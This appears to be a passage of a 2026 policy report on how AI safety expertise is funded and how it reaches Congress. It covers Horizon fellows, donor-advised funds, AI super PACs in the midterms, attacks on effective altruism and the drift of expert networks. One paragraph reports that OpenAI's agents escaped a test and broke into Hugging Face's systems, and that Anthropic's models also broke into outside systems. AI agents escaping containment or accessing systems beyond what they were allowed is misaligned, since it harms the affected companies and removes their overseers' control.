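Adjusted for inflation, the 2025 total is more than forty times what conservative foundations are known to have spent on law and economics from 1985 to 1989. But much of the 2025 money pays for work that doesn't place people in policy jobs, such as those in Senate offices. Coefficient gave $157 million to technical safety research that year, up from $46 million in 2024.

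Much of the Horizon Institute for Public Service's funding is hard to trace. Grantable, a website that compiles tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, gave $11.8 million of this, or 39 percent. More than half came from three institutions that manage donor-advised funds. A donor puts money into such a fund, takes the tax deduction, and later recommends where the money should go, but the tax filing names only the institution. Open Philanthropy used to make some of its own grants through one of the three, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so its share of Horizon's funding could be well over 39 percent.

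### The collapse of FTX

For most of 2022, AI safety appeared to have a second major donor. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund that February and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion within the year, partly for AI safety. The fund had committed about $130 million by the end of June. In November, FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had taken billions of dollars from customers' accounts, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

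The Future Fund's staff resigned, and grantees who had hired people because of its promises had to find the money elsewhere. The lawyers handling the bankruptcy could also ask grantees to return money they had already received. Effective Ventures, a charity that ran several effective altruism projects, agreed to return about $27 million.

FTX shows that adding a donor can add a new risk, and that relying on one kind of wealth is dangerous. The OpenAI Foundation's money depends on OpenAI's value, Anthropic's staff hold Anthropic shares, and Moskovitz made his fortune in technology. A crash in AI shares would simultaneously reduce how much many of these donors could give, even if all of them were honest.

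### Money from Anthropic's founders and staff

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $3.7 billion each, based on an earlier company valuation of $183 billion, which would make the pledges worth about $21 billion. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). If the founders' stakes have grown nearly as fast as the company's value, their pledges are now worth roughly $100 billion. Giving 1 percent of that to AI safety each year would provide about $1 billion, nearly twice the bulletin's total for 2025.

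Other employees are becoming rich too. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of their shares, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports. Much of the money may go to charities close to effective altruism, and Transformer found that people disagree about whether that would be good.

The main danger is that experts censor themselves. Someone who tests Anthropic's models, or advises a committee on how to regulate them, may hesitate to offend people who could fund her next job, even if nobody at Anthropic asks her for anything.

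Some critics say the problem already exists. The Washington Examiner investigation *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) claims that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn the public about AI. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) describes Coefficient as close to many AI executives, especially at Anthropic. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which funds reporters' fellowships and publishes Transformer, answers such concerns with a policy that gives funders no say over its journalism.

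The 2021 investments show that some financial ties are real, but sharing a donor with Anthropic does not put a group under its control. The Center for AI Safety received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy in its early years. In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic was due to go public, the center joined a statement accusing the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about the danger. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls this a "reckless attempt".

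One outspoken group does not prove that the others feel free to speak, since a small think tank may need the money more. A fairer test would check whether groups with Anthropic-linked donors criticise Anthropic as readily as they criticise OpenAI for similar conduct.

### Spending on the 2026 elections

The same companies and donors also spend money on elections, mainly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. This money pays for advertisements rather than training. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

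| Group | Main backers | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million); Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale | Light national regulation that overrides state laws |
| Public First | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) | Stronger safeguards |
| Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers, unions and parents | Stronger regulation |

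Leading the Future is by far the richest, having raised more than $140 million by October (Curi, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, 2026). Guardrails Alliance, whose backers Constantin describes in *Guardrails Alliance* (2026), had raised $11.7 million, including money for its non-profit arm. Its supporters have had some effect outside elections. After pressure from technology workers, including an internal revolt at OpenAI, Brockman dropped his plan to give Leading the Future a second $25 million.

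The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculates that Leading the Future and Public First spent $21.3 million for or against him, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. The $21.3 million equals about 70 percent of the grants Horizon received in three years. Most of it supported Bores, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's spending did not elect an opponent of regulation.

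Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive race, and she lost in November. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost. Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, so it is hard to tell from these results what the money achieved. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) mentions a poll in which about three-quarters of likely voters in three states said an AI super PAC's support would put them off a candidate. But Guardrails Alliance paid for that poll, and voters do not always know who is paying for an advertisement.

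The two sides' totals are hard to compare because Anthropic can be counted on either side. Campaign Legal Center found that AI companies (including Anthropic), executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups before the election. Curi's figure for AI safety groups and individual donors is $48 million. Anyone who subtracts one figure from the other could easily count money for stronger regulation as money against it.

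Some spending falls between campaigning and training experts. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to Public First's non-profit arm on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. The gift may still free other donations for campaigns. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the non-profit has announced a $15 million project to persuade conservatives to support AI safeguards. That is half of Horizon's three-year total, and it will go toward changing opinions rather than placing specialists.

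### Reducing dependence on donors

The obvious remedy is to find more donors, which Coefficient is trying to do. In 2025 it more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, to over $200 million across all its causes. This protects grantees if Moskovitz loses interest. It does less to diversify the judgement behind the grants, because the same staff recommend them. Donors who employ their own advisers, and whose money does not come from AI, would help more.

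An endowment would let an organisation ignore its donors, but it is expensive. Horizon received about $10 million a year in grants from 2022 to 2024. Replacing those grants with an endowment that pays out 5 percent a year would take $200 million, half of what Coefficient gave to all AI safety work in 2025. People who expect the decisive years to come soon will not want to tie up that much money. A three-year reserve would cost $30 million and give Horizon time to replace a donor who left. Olin, which did not plan to fund its grantees forever, closed on schedule in 2005.

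It would be easier for think tanks and fellowship programmes to disclose who is behind each large grant from a donor-advised fund and whether that person owns shares in AI companies. Officials could then decide how sceptical to be. The elections showed that legal disclosure requirements work only if they are enforced. Leading the Future paid more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which made it hard to see who did the work. Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission in May, but by late October the commission did not have enough members to act. Leading the Future says its methods are legal.

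Donors can also agree to limit their control by giving general support for several years and leaving hiring, placements and publications to the grantee. Berger warns his staff against assuming they have all the answers and treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". Bundy's committee at Ford went further by putting respected outsiders between the donor and the grantees. But no rule can stop an organisation from guessing what its donor wants to hear, especially if that donor pays for most of the jobs in its field.

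The most direct alternative is for governments to pay for expertise themselves, which removes the private donor but makes the experts depend on whoever controls the budget. Congress once had its own advisers on technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in the 1970s under a board split equally between the parties. A new Republican majority stopped funding it in 1995, when it cost a little over $20 million a year. The law that created it is still in force, so Congress could revive it by funding it again. In 2019 a House committee approved $6 million for this, but the final budget left the money out.

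Individual members can also hire their own specialists, as Representative Nathaniel Moran planned to do. House offices pay their employees from a public allowance, and House rules bar private donors from topping up those salaries, though an outside programme may pay for a fellow. If Moran's AI aide is an ordinary employee, taxpayers pay the salary. A member can have only 18 permanent staff, so an AI specialist takes a place that could go to someone who helps constituents.

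Giving each of the 435 House members an AI policy aide, at $100,000 per aide, would cost about $44 million a year. That is close to the old technology office's last budget, adjusted for inflation. The office would probably give better technical advice, because its staff could specialise and would not have to handle other business. But an aide knows what her member cares about and can speak up before a vote, which a central office cannot do through a report.

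## What makes privately backed experts credible to government?

Congressional offices seem to trust privately funded experts mainly because they find them useful. Some legislators also took warnings about AI more seriously once events began to match them. Neutrality and disclosure make accusations easier to answer, but there is little evidence that they win much trust. Even a trusted expert may owe her position to a private donor, and critics on the left and right object to that. Since September 2026, the Trump administration has also attacked AI safety advocates for their links to effective altruism (EA).

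### Five conditions for influence

The political scientist Mai'a Cross identified five conditions under which experts are more likely to persuade governments. In 2020, Belfield applied them to AI researchers, a much wider group than the safety movement, and thought all five broadly held. The table updates his assessment for the safety movement.

| Condition | Belfield in 2020 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
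| The issue is uncertain and prominent | Yes, though the sense of crisis might fade | Still uncertain, and far more prominent |
| Experts can reach decision-makers and understand them | Yes, and likely to continue | Good in Congress, poor in the White House |
| The field has respected data, and the experts' goals fit those of existing institutions | Yes, and the data would probably improve | Better data, but goals that clash with the administration's |
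| Policy is at an early or technical stage | Yes, but the terms of debate would become more fixed | Mostly over, though the details of bills are still open |
| Experts are credible and more united than their rivals | Fairly, though rivals might become more united | Divided over a pause and over Anthropic |

Belfield expected AI to become more political, and it has. He also thought the sense of crisis might fade as the novelty wore off, but *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that a recent Politico poll found 63 percent of Americans believe AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

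Public concern can hurt the experts as well as help them. When few voters cared about AI, officials could leave it to specialists, but a president now has good reason to take a position himself, so Cross's first condition can undermine her fourth.

Specialists also talk about uncertainty in a way that alarms other people, few of whom would board an aircraft if its maker gave a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that a researcher who gives those odds for AI may mostly mean that nobody knows.

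Access now depends heavily on which part of government an expert wants to reach. Horizon's fellows work for members of both parties in Congress. But when Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Dario Amodei and Trump, White House officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

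### What earns an official's trust

Experts are considered for their technical skill, and they seem to keep the job by being useful. Hosting a fellow is weak evidence that an office trusts them, because the office gets a specialist for free. Hiring the fellow afterwards, at public expense, is much stronger evidence. The Senate Commerce Committee did this with a Horizon fellow who had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. One of the first successes that Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, mentioned to The Chronicle of Philanthropy was a fellow's help in running the health department's programme of free Covid tests and masks, which had nothing to do with AI.

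Critics also question whether these are the right skills. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a country that ignores its aviation safety engineers and instead pays new graduates to worry about superintelligent dogs flying drones. The comparison is unfair to people who test AI models for a living, but someone who understands how a model works may know little about how regulators have handled other dangerous products. A movement that recruits mostly young technical people should expect this criticism.

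The best evidence that open debate with opponents earns trust comes from the Federalist Society's panels with liberal professors. Nobody has tested whether it does so in AI policy.

Horizon takes no policy positions and says it refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. This may help it work with both parties. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. But the article was a critical investigation, so these commitments have not protected Horizon from suspicion.

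Disclosing funders has a similar record. When Nathan Leamer, who runs an industry-backed advocacy group, attacked the news outlet Transformer over its funding, the outlet referred readers to a full list of its donors in *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy that created it*. This did not stop the attack, but it let readers check his claims. Horizon's critics can check less because the two largest grants that Grantable lists for 2024, of $7.5 million and $3.4 million, came through donor-advised funds, which conceal the original donors.

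Some AI safety campaigners disclose less than their opponents. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that the industry's main super PAC, Leading the Future, names all its donors, while the safety side's super PACs get much of their money through a non-profit that does not have to name its own. The criticism is more persuasive because Transformer itself has AI safety donors.

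Predictions that came true have clearer evidence behind them. In 2024 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chaired the House AI Task Force, said he would not legislate just because people were scared of advanced models. He told Politico he needed to know "what is the threat or the harm" (*In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*). The task force's Republican chair, Jay Obernolte, called licensing advanced AI "the wrong path".

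On 21 July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Lieu said the danger was "no longer theoretical". Obernolte introduced a revised version of another AI bill the same day. Lieu had heard the experts' arguments for years, but he changed his position apparently because of an event that resembled their warnings.

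Obernolte is a weaker example, because his bill already existed in some form. Lieu also credited the incident, not the people who had predicted it. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models broke into outside systems too. These incidents confirm that developers can lose control of an AI agent, but they are much weaker evidence about the likelihood of the worst outcomes, such as extinction. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity.

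### Politico's investigation of Horizon

Horizon's fellows became controversial in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The three senators leading work on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing system for AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. At least two fellows attended a closed Senate forum with technology executives.

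Politico also documented ties between the fellowship's first funder, Open Philanthropy, and AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the funder's case studies of how fields grow, sat on Anthropic's four-person board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Both Horizon and Open Philanthropy said they did not screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy described the fellowship as open to people who shared its concern with global catastrophes. The document also said the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect a particular worldview. Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer had this wording.

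Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Congress may be able to deal with both kinds of risk, and Okezue Bell, in a written statement to the Senate's AI forum, called the conflict between them a "false choice". But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who had co-written a White House blueprint on AI rights, thought Congress might act on AI only once before it lost interest. If so, it matters a great deal who sets the priorities for that attempt.

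The critics also thought that licensing would benefit OpenAI and Anthropic, because few competitors could afford to comply. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) went further and said that Open Philanthropy was clearly trying to protect the profits of Silicon Valley incumbents.

Zwetsloot answered that the fellowship pursued no policy goals and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the organization had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Levine also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said that the senator decided policy and that senior aides supervised his fellow.

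Some people within EA were more self-critical. In an online discussion titled *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA*, one commenter questioned the strategy of working inside AI companies and cited the activist Holly Elmore, who had written that many EA institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause for fear of losing influence.

Three years later, the claim that the fellows served the big AI companies looks weak. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing before the article appeared, Congress has not adopted it, and OpenAI's president has given millions to a super PAC that wants light regulation. Politico itself reported in 2024 that industry lobbyists were gaining the advantage.

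The fear that concern about extinction would crowd out present harms is harder to assess. One of the few AI laws Congress has passed since then, the Take It Down Act of 2025, deals with sexual images published without the consent of the people shown, including AI-generated ones. So the fellows did not prevent all action on present harms, but nobody knows whether Congress would have done more without them.

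The conflict-of-interest complaint has held up best because it does not depend on anyone's motives. The financial and family ties were real, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

### The campaign against effective altruism

By late 2025, conservatives were investigating Horizon too. The Washington Examiner found that one fellow had supported export controls on advanced chips at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another had studied them at the Commerce Department. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority for the best chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it.

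The Examiner repeated the 2023 article's complaint that the AI industry was inserting its staffers into Congress. That complaint does not fit export controls well, since they cost the chipmaker Nvidia sales.

The Trump administration joined the criticism of effective altruism and the push for AI safety after Amodei and other company leaders called for slower AI development in September 2026. Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that "The whole thing is a hoax." A Defense Department account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, an under secretary there, called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian". Trump's adviser David Sacks described EA-linked organisations as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports these remarks, and *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI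 meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes a wider online effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

A week later, a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump was circulating in the White House. The adviser accused EA of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to its interest in animal welfare, and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who had built the network. The memo also covered abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but Curi and Caputo note that it did not directly tie these to Dario Amodei.

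Nolan and Forlini describe the attacks as a way to discredit public worry about AI before it leads to legislation. The timing supports this, though the administration also says a slowdown would help China.

EA also has critics on the left. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Conservatives now make a related argument about Anthropic. In late November, a week after the company's stock market debut, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* (Wilcox, 2026) accused it of spreading fear to tilt regulation in its favour. Raji and others had warned in 2023 that rules based on fear of AI would benefit Anthropic.

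Leaders in the effective altruism (EA) movement chose to explain themselves publicly. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that EA's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He also said global health had for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the charity platform Giving What We Can, thought it was good that EA had no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

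The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped start the movement, replied to the administration in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026). He pointed to donations that should save more than 340,000 lives. That is a good answer to the claim that effective altruists care more about shrimp than people, but it does not explain why people who fund malaria charities should also pay for Senate staff.

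Anthropic has distanced itself from effective altruism (EA). Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she did not "identify with that terminology". Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, and some of the company's early investors have ties to EA, so such statements may do more harm than the ties themselves. If the company described its past links openly, reporters would have less to expose.

### Ties and coordination

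The most detailed claim of coordination is in Wang's (2026) *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. Wang alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown, and focuses on *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter that more than a thousand AI company employees signed a week after the Hugging Face disclosure.

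Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had helped organise the letter. Wang links Guidelight's leaders to EA through past jobs, an online forum account, a 2016 conference talk and a political donation. One of them, Page Hedley, was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but that fund collapsed in 2022, before Hedley held the post.

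Wang also notes that Anthropic ranks first or second among sources of campaign money for Obernolte and Lieu, who introduced bills two days after the disclosure. This is a better reason for suspicion, because Anthropic could gain from the rules Congress writes. Still, both men had an obvious public reason to act that week.

Shared donors and former colleagues make coordination easier, but they do not prove it happened. Stronger evidence would be a plan from before the event, instructions from a donor, or a grant that depended on taking a position. Wang offers none of these. A premeditated campaign is also less likely because the crisis began when OpenAI's own agents broke into another company.

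However, some coordination is well documented. The employees' letter named the two organisations that had supported it. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes AI safety groups recruiting online content creators to spread warnings about AI. Campaigners of all kinds do this, and the public can judge it when they know who is paying.

Secrecy does more damage to experts' credibility. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, emailed an AI licensing proposal to members of a network of policy groups and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep the document and its authorship "off the public internet". RAND told Politico that the draft was not final, which is a reasonable explanation, but the request made ordinary policy work look like something to hide.

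Some critics also exaggerate the money involved. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, said that EA-linked donors had spent $5.9 billion over six years, and the New York Post presented this as spending by "doomers". Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the Post's account deceptive. The total covers non-profit grants in general, and if Robinson is right about global health, much of the money went to causes unrelated to AI.

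### Should donors choose who advises lawmakers?

The democratic objection to privately funded staff applies even if every fellow is honest and gives good advice. A donor has still decided that Congress needs more specialists in AI risk than in, say, prison conditions, and has paid an organisation to find them. Those specialists help decide which problems reach a member and which solutions get drafted. A member who knows little about AI can reject a bad proposal, but may never notice that a good one is missing.

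Voters can remove a member of Congress but not the donor who funds a fellow in the member's office. People whose cause has no rich supporters cannot place experts of their own. Because offices often hire their fellows, the donor's choice can affect Congress long after the grant ends.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, imagined the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using a nominally independent foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices. This is a useful test for privately funded AI experts, because anyone who would object to the AIPAC arrangement would need to explain why AI is different.

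Supporters of the fellowships correctly reply that Congress lacks technical staff. That is a reason to have experts, but Congress could pay for them itself, so the shortage justifies donor-funded fellowships only as a temporary measure.

Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that other fellowships, including those of TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, work the same way. This shows that Congress has long accepted the practice, which a 1970 law allows. But anyone who objects to donors choosing advisers can object to all of these programmes. The two organisations also have financial ties to Horizon, which recently gave grants to both, according to the non-profit database Impala, though Horizon's grants totalled only about $147,000 in 2024.

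Supporters also say that industry lobbies far more. This is a good reason not to abolish the fellowships while leaving the lobbyists in place. However, a member knows that a lobbyist represents a client and, if sensible, discounts what he says. A fellow works in the member's office and gives advice as a colleague, so it matters more that the member knows who pays her.

The best reply is that elected members still decide, since their offices choose the fellows and supervise their work. This answers the charge that a donor is inserting people into Congress, but it does not fully answer the democratic objection, because members choose from a group of candidates that somebody else has paid to assemble.

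Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, who made the complaint about industry staffers, would bar fellows from issues on which their funder has policy interests. That could keep Horizon's AI specialists from working on AI, which would defeat the program's purpose. A narrower rule could bar them only from work that might enrich their funder. Horizon could also have fellows selected by a panel that no donor appoints, but only public funding would remove private donors from the selection entirely.

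### Keeping both parties

AI safety has few conservatives. About 70 percent of effective altruists lean left, according to a 2024 survey that Nolan and Forlini cite. AE Studio, a company that does AI alignment research, surveyed effective altruists and alignment researchers the same year, and more than 98 percent described themselves as something other than conservative. That figure is higher partly because it includes centrists and libertarians.

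AE Studio was pitching AI safety to Republicans before Trump's 2024 victory, and described the results in *Making a conservative case for alignment*. Its staff explained how the technology worked before they proposed any policy, and stressed competition with China and security failures at AI companies. They reported that Republican officials became much more interested once they understood the technology. But AE Studio was judging its own work, and it was seeking government money for the kind of research it does.

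AE Studio also thought Trump would probably be sympathetic, because he had called "super duper AI" frightening. Less than two years later, he called the danger a hoax. Persuading congressional staff evidently did not protect the cause from a president who saw it as a threat to his plans.

Humans First tried to unite the parties and then gave up. In March 2026 it brought Trump supporters and left-wing activists together in a New York church hall. A month later it relaunched as a conservative group under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise Trump's rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the cross-party version was a great idea in theory but that left and right work in completely different ways. In May, more than 60 Trump loyalists signed the group's letter asking him to have the most powerful AI models examined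 and approved before release.

The conservative version quickly won support that few safety researchers could have won themselves. But some Trump allies suspected that Humans First was a front for effective altruists, because it had grown out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, with early money from Open Philanthropy. Kremer said that the group had become independent before she joined and had taken no money from Moskovitz.

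Both critics and supporters of this outreach have raised concerns about whether the conservatives representing it are sincere. The Bull Moose Project accused EA donors of hiring Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover", and AE Studio warned that the cause needed real conservatives rather than people pretending to be conservative.

AI safety still has support from both parties in Congress. Republicans Moran and Obernolte both introduced bills in July. But that was before the September attacks, and supporting regulation may have become politically riskier for Republicans since then. Nolan and Forlini write that public worry seems to have grown since the attacks began, but their article appeared only about a week into the campaign, too soon to measure its effect.

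The cause will probably keep Republican support more easily than the network will. A Republican member can back an incident-reporting law because his voters are worried, without any contact with effective altruists. An expert who wants a job in this administration may be rejected for having effective altruism on her CV. The next evidence will come when Republican offices decide whether to keep taking Horizon's fellows for the 2027 class.

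## Do expert networks stay faithful to their founding goals?

The Federalist Society still runs the kind of debates its founders wanted in 1982, but many of its members have changed their minds about what a good judge does. Law and economics became a permanent part of American law schools, but without much of the political slant its donors had hoped for. In AI safety, people who started with the same worry now accuse one another of abandoning it. Some of these changes are goal drift, but others may be sensible responses to what people learned.

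### Aims, beliefs and uses

An organisation can change its aims. A group founded to study catastrophic AI risk might accept grants for general technology policy until few of its staff work on catastrophic risk. Its members can also change their beliefs while its mission statement stays the same. Or others can use its ideas for a different purpose, as when a company cites a safety test as a reason for lawmakers not to regulate it.

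Most accusations of betrayal are based on a decision, such as a vote or a new job, but a person may make that decision without having changed her beliefs since she joined. These accusations don't draw on budgets, which show what an organisation is working on, or on repeated surveys of the same people, which would show whether they had changed their minds.

### Why networks drift

Once membership in a network helps people get jobs, some will join mainly for that reason. In December 2020, a commentator who often spoke at Federalist Society events wrote that many lawyers saw membership as mandatory for advancement in Republican administrations (excerpted in Hot Air's *How the conservative legal movement stopped Trump from overturning the election*). Suppose a network starts with 1,000 members who believe in its goals and adds 200 people a year, half of whom join mainly to advance their careers.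 If nobody leaves, these career-minded members will make up a third of the network after ten years, even if the founders' views haven't changed.

AI safety may be reaching this stage. MATS, the training programme for safety researchers, received roughly 20 times as many applications as three years earlier, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Many of the applicants are surely sincere, but a selection panel will find it harder to identify them.

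Members also adopt their employers' priorities, often without being told to. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for unflattering implications. Researchers who expected trouble getting clearance had little reason to start a project. This is one anonymous account, though it describes a common problem in corporate research. Someone who spends five years choosing projects the company will let her publish may come to think those are the important ones.

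The sociologist Robert Michels described a third cause in *Political Parties* (1911). He studied Germany's Social Democrats, a party that preached revolution but employed many officials who depended on it for their income and status. These officials became cautious because a real confrontation with the state might destroy the party. Michels thought every large organisation would end up with leaders who protected it at the expense of its purpose, and he called this the iron law of oligarchy. Expert networks are usually much smaller, but their leaders have an extra reason for caution because they need government officials to keep talking to them.

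Allies can also demand loyalty on matters the network never agreed to take up. Mike Davis runs the Article III Project, which had campaigned to confirm judges from the Federalist Society. By 2025 he was complaining that the Society's leaders had "abandoned" Donald Trump during his prosecutions (Townhall, 2025). The Society had never promised to defend a politician in court, but Davis evidently thought it owed Trump support in return for his appointments.

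### Law and economics without the politics

The Olin Foundation's officers believed that economics was inherently more conservative than most of what law schools taught, so they expected funding for law and economics to help their side, even though they had little control over how elite schools used the money. Steven Teles found that the field instead came to resemble academic economics. Moderate liberals increasingly dominated it, and the work became so mathematical that many law professors lost interest.

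A former Olin Fellow at Yale, discussing Teles's book on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, thought the foundation had also overestimated its effect on students. Yale Law School gave financial aid only according to need, so Olin's money for student fellows replaced aid the school would have paid anyway. The school could then spend the savings on things Olin disliked. The fellow remembered no special duties or benefits except an annual reception. Yet the foundation proudly reported in a 2000 memo that 61 former fellows had become professors at American law schools.

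The same writer thought that economic reasoning had spread widely. He suspected that a speaker at most respectable law schools who mentioned the "exploited workers" of the nineteenth century would have to define "exploited", while historians at their own conferences would probably let it pass. This is only one professor's impression, but it fits Teles's account that law professors adopted the method but not the politics.

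Henry Manne's course for judges probably moved some votes against regulators, but Manne chose the teachers. Once universities were choosing the economists, donors could no longer expect the same conclusions. This counts as drift if the goal was Olin's, because the field it paid for stopped favouring free markets so reliably, but a scholar who wanted to understand contracts better got what she wanted.

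John M. Olin had protected his own foundation from a similar change by telling it to spend his whole bequest within a generation. *Law and economics 2.0* (Parloff, 2008) reports that it disbanded in late 2005. The usual explanation is that Olin did not trust future trustees he would never meet. Conservatives of his time often cited the Ford Foundation, which they believed had turned a carmaker's fortune against business. Henry Ford II left its board in frustration in the 1970s.

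The closing date kept Olin's money away from people who might have redirected it, but it left law and economics open to a new donor with other ideas. In 2008 the Kauffman Foundation put $10 million into the field. Its research director, Robert Litan, complained that the field had become "incredibly mathematical" and said it had lost its funding. Litan had worked in the Clinton administration and wanted to "torque the movement" towards research on entrepreneurship and growth.

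### From restraint to original meaning

In the early 1980s many conservatives thought liberal judges had been making policy that should be left to legislatures and agencies. In Chevron (1984), the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes, and conservatives saw this as a necessary check on liberal judges. According to Deseret News, many lawyers in the Federalist Society later turned against the decision because agencies were using their freedom to expand regulation that conservatives disliked. The Court abandoned the rule in 2024.

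Originalism pushed members in the same direction. An originalist who is convinced that a law conflicts with the Constitution's original meaning has to strike it down, however popular it is, while a judge who favors restraint can uphold it if the conflict is debatable. Law professor Josh Blackman argues that restraint was a natural choice for conservatives while they were a minority on the Court. Now, he writes, "Judges with courage have more cachet than those seeking passive restraint."

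The Society's stated aim has always been that judges should say what the law is, not what they wish it were. Its members changed their minds about how judges should do this. The timing is suspicious, since conservatives became keener on judicial power as they gained more of it. But ending judicial deference to agencies also limits agencies under Republican administrations, so the new rule doesn't just serve partisan interests.

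Critics think judges' use of originalism has changed more than the theory itself. Henry Farrell argues in Programmable Mutter that power has corrupted the movement's ideas, because people who demanded limits on government now apply them mainly to their opponents. Michael Luttig, a conservative former judge, reached a similar conclusion in 2024, when the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution. He called originalism "a dead letter" that the justices revived when it suited them.

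Robert George, a Princeton professor and longtime member, accepts that people who only want a certain result can abuse any theory. He suggests testing judges by asking whether they can name cases in which they wished the law were different and followed it anyway, as a good judge should be able to do. The test is useful, but it works best for constitutional cases. A former Supreme Court clerk replied to Farrell that many important disputes do not depend on originalism, even in the conservative justices' own view.

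### The loyalty test of 2020

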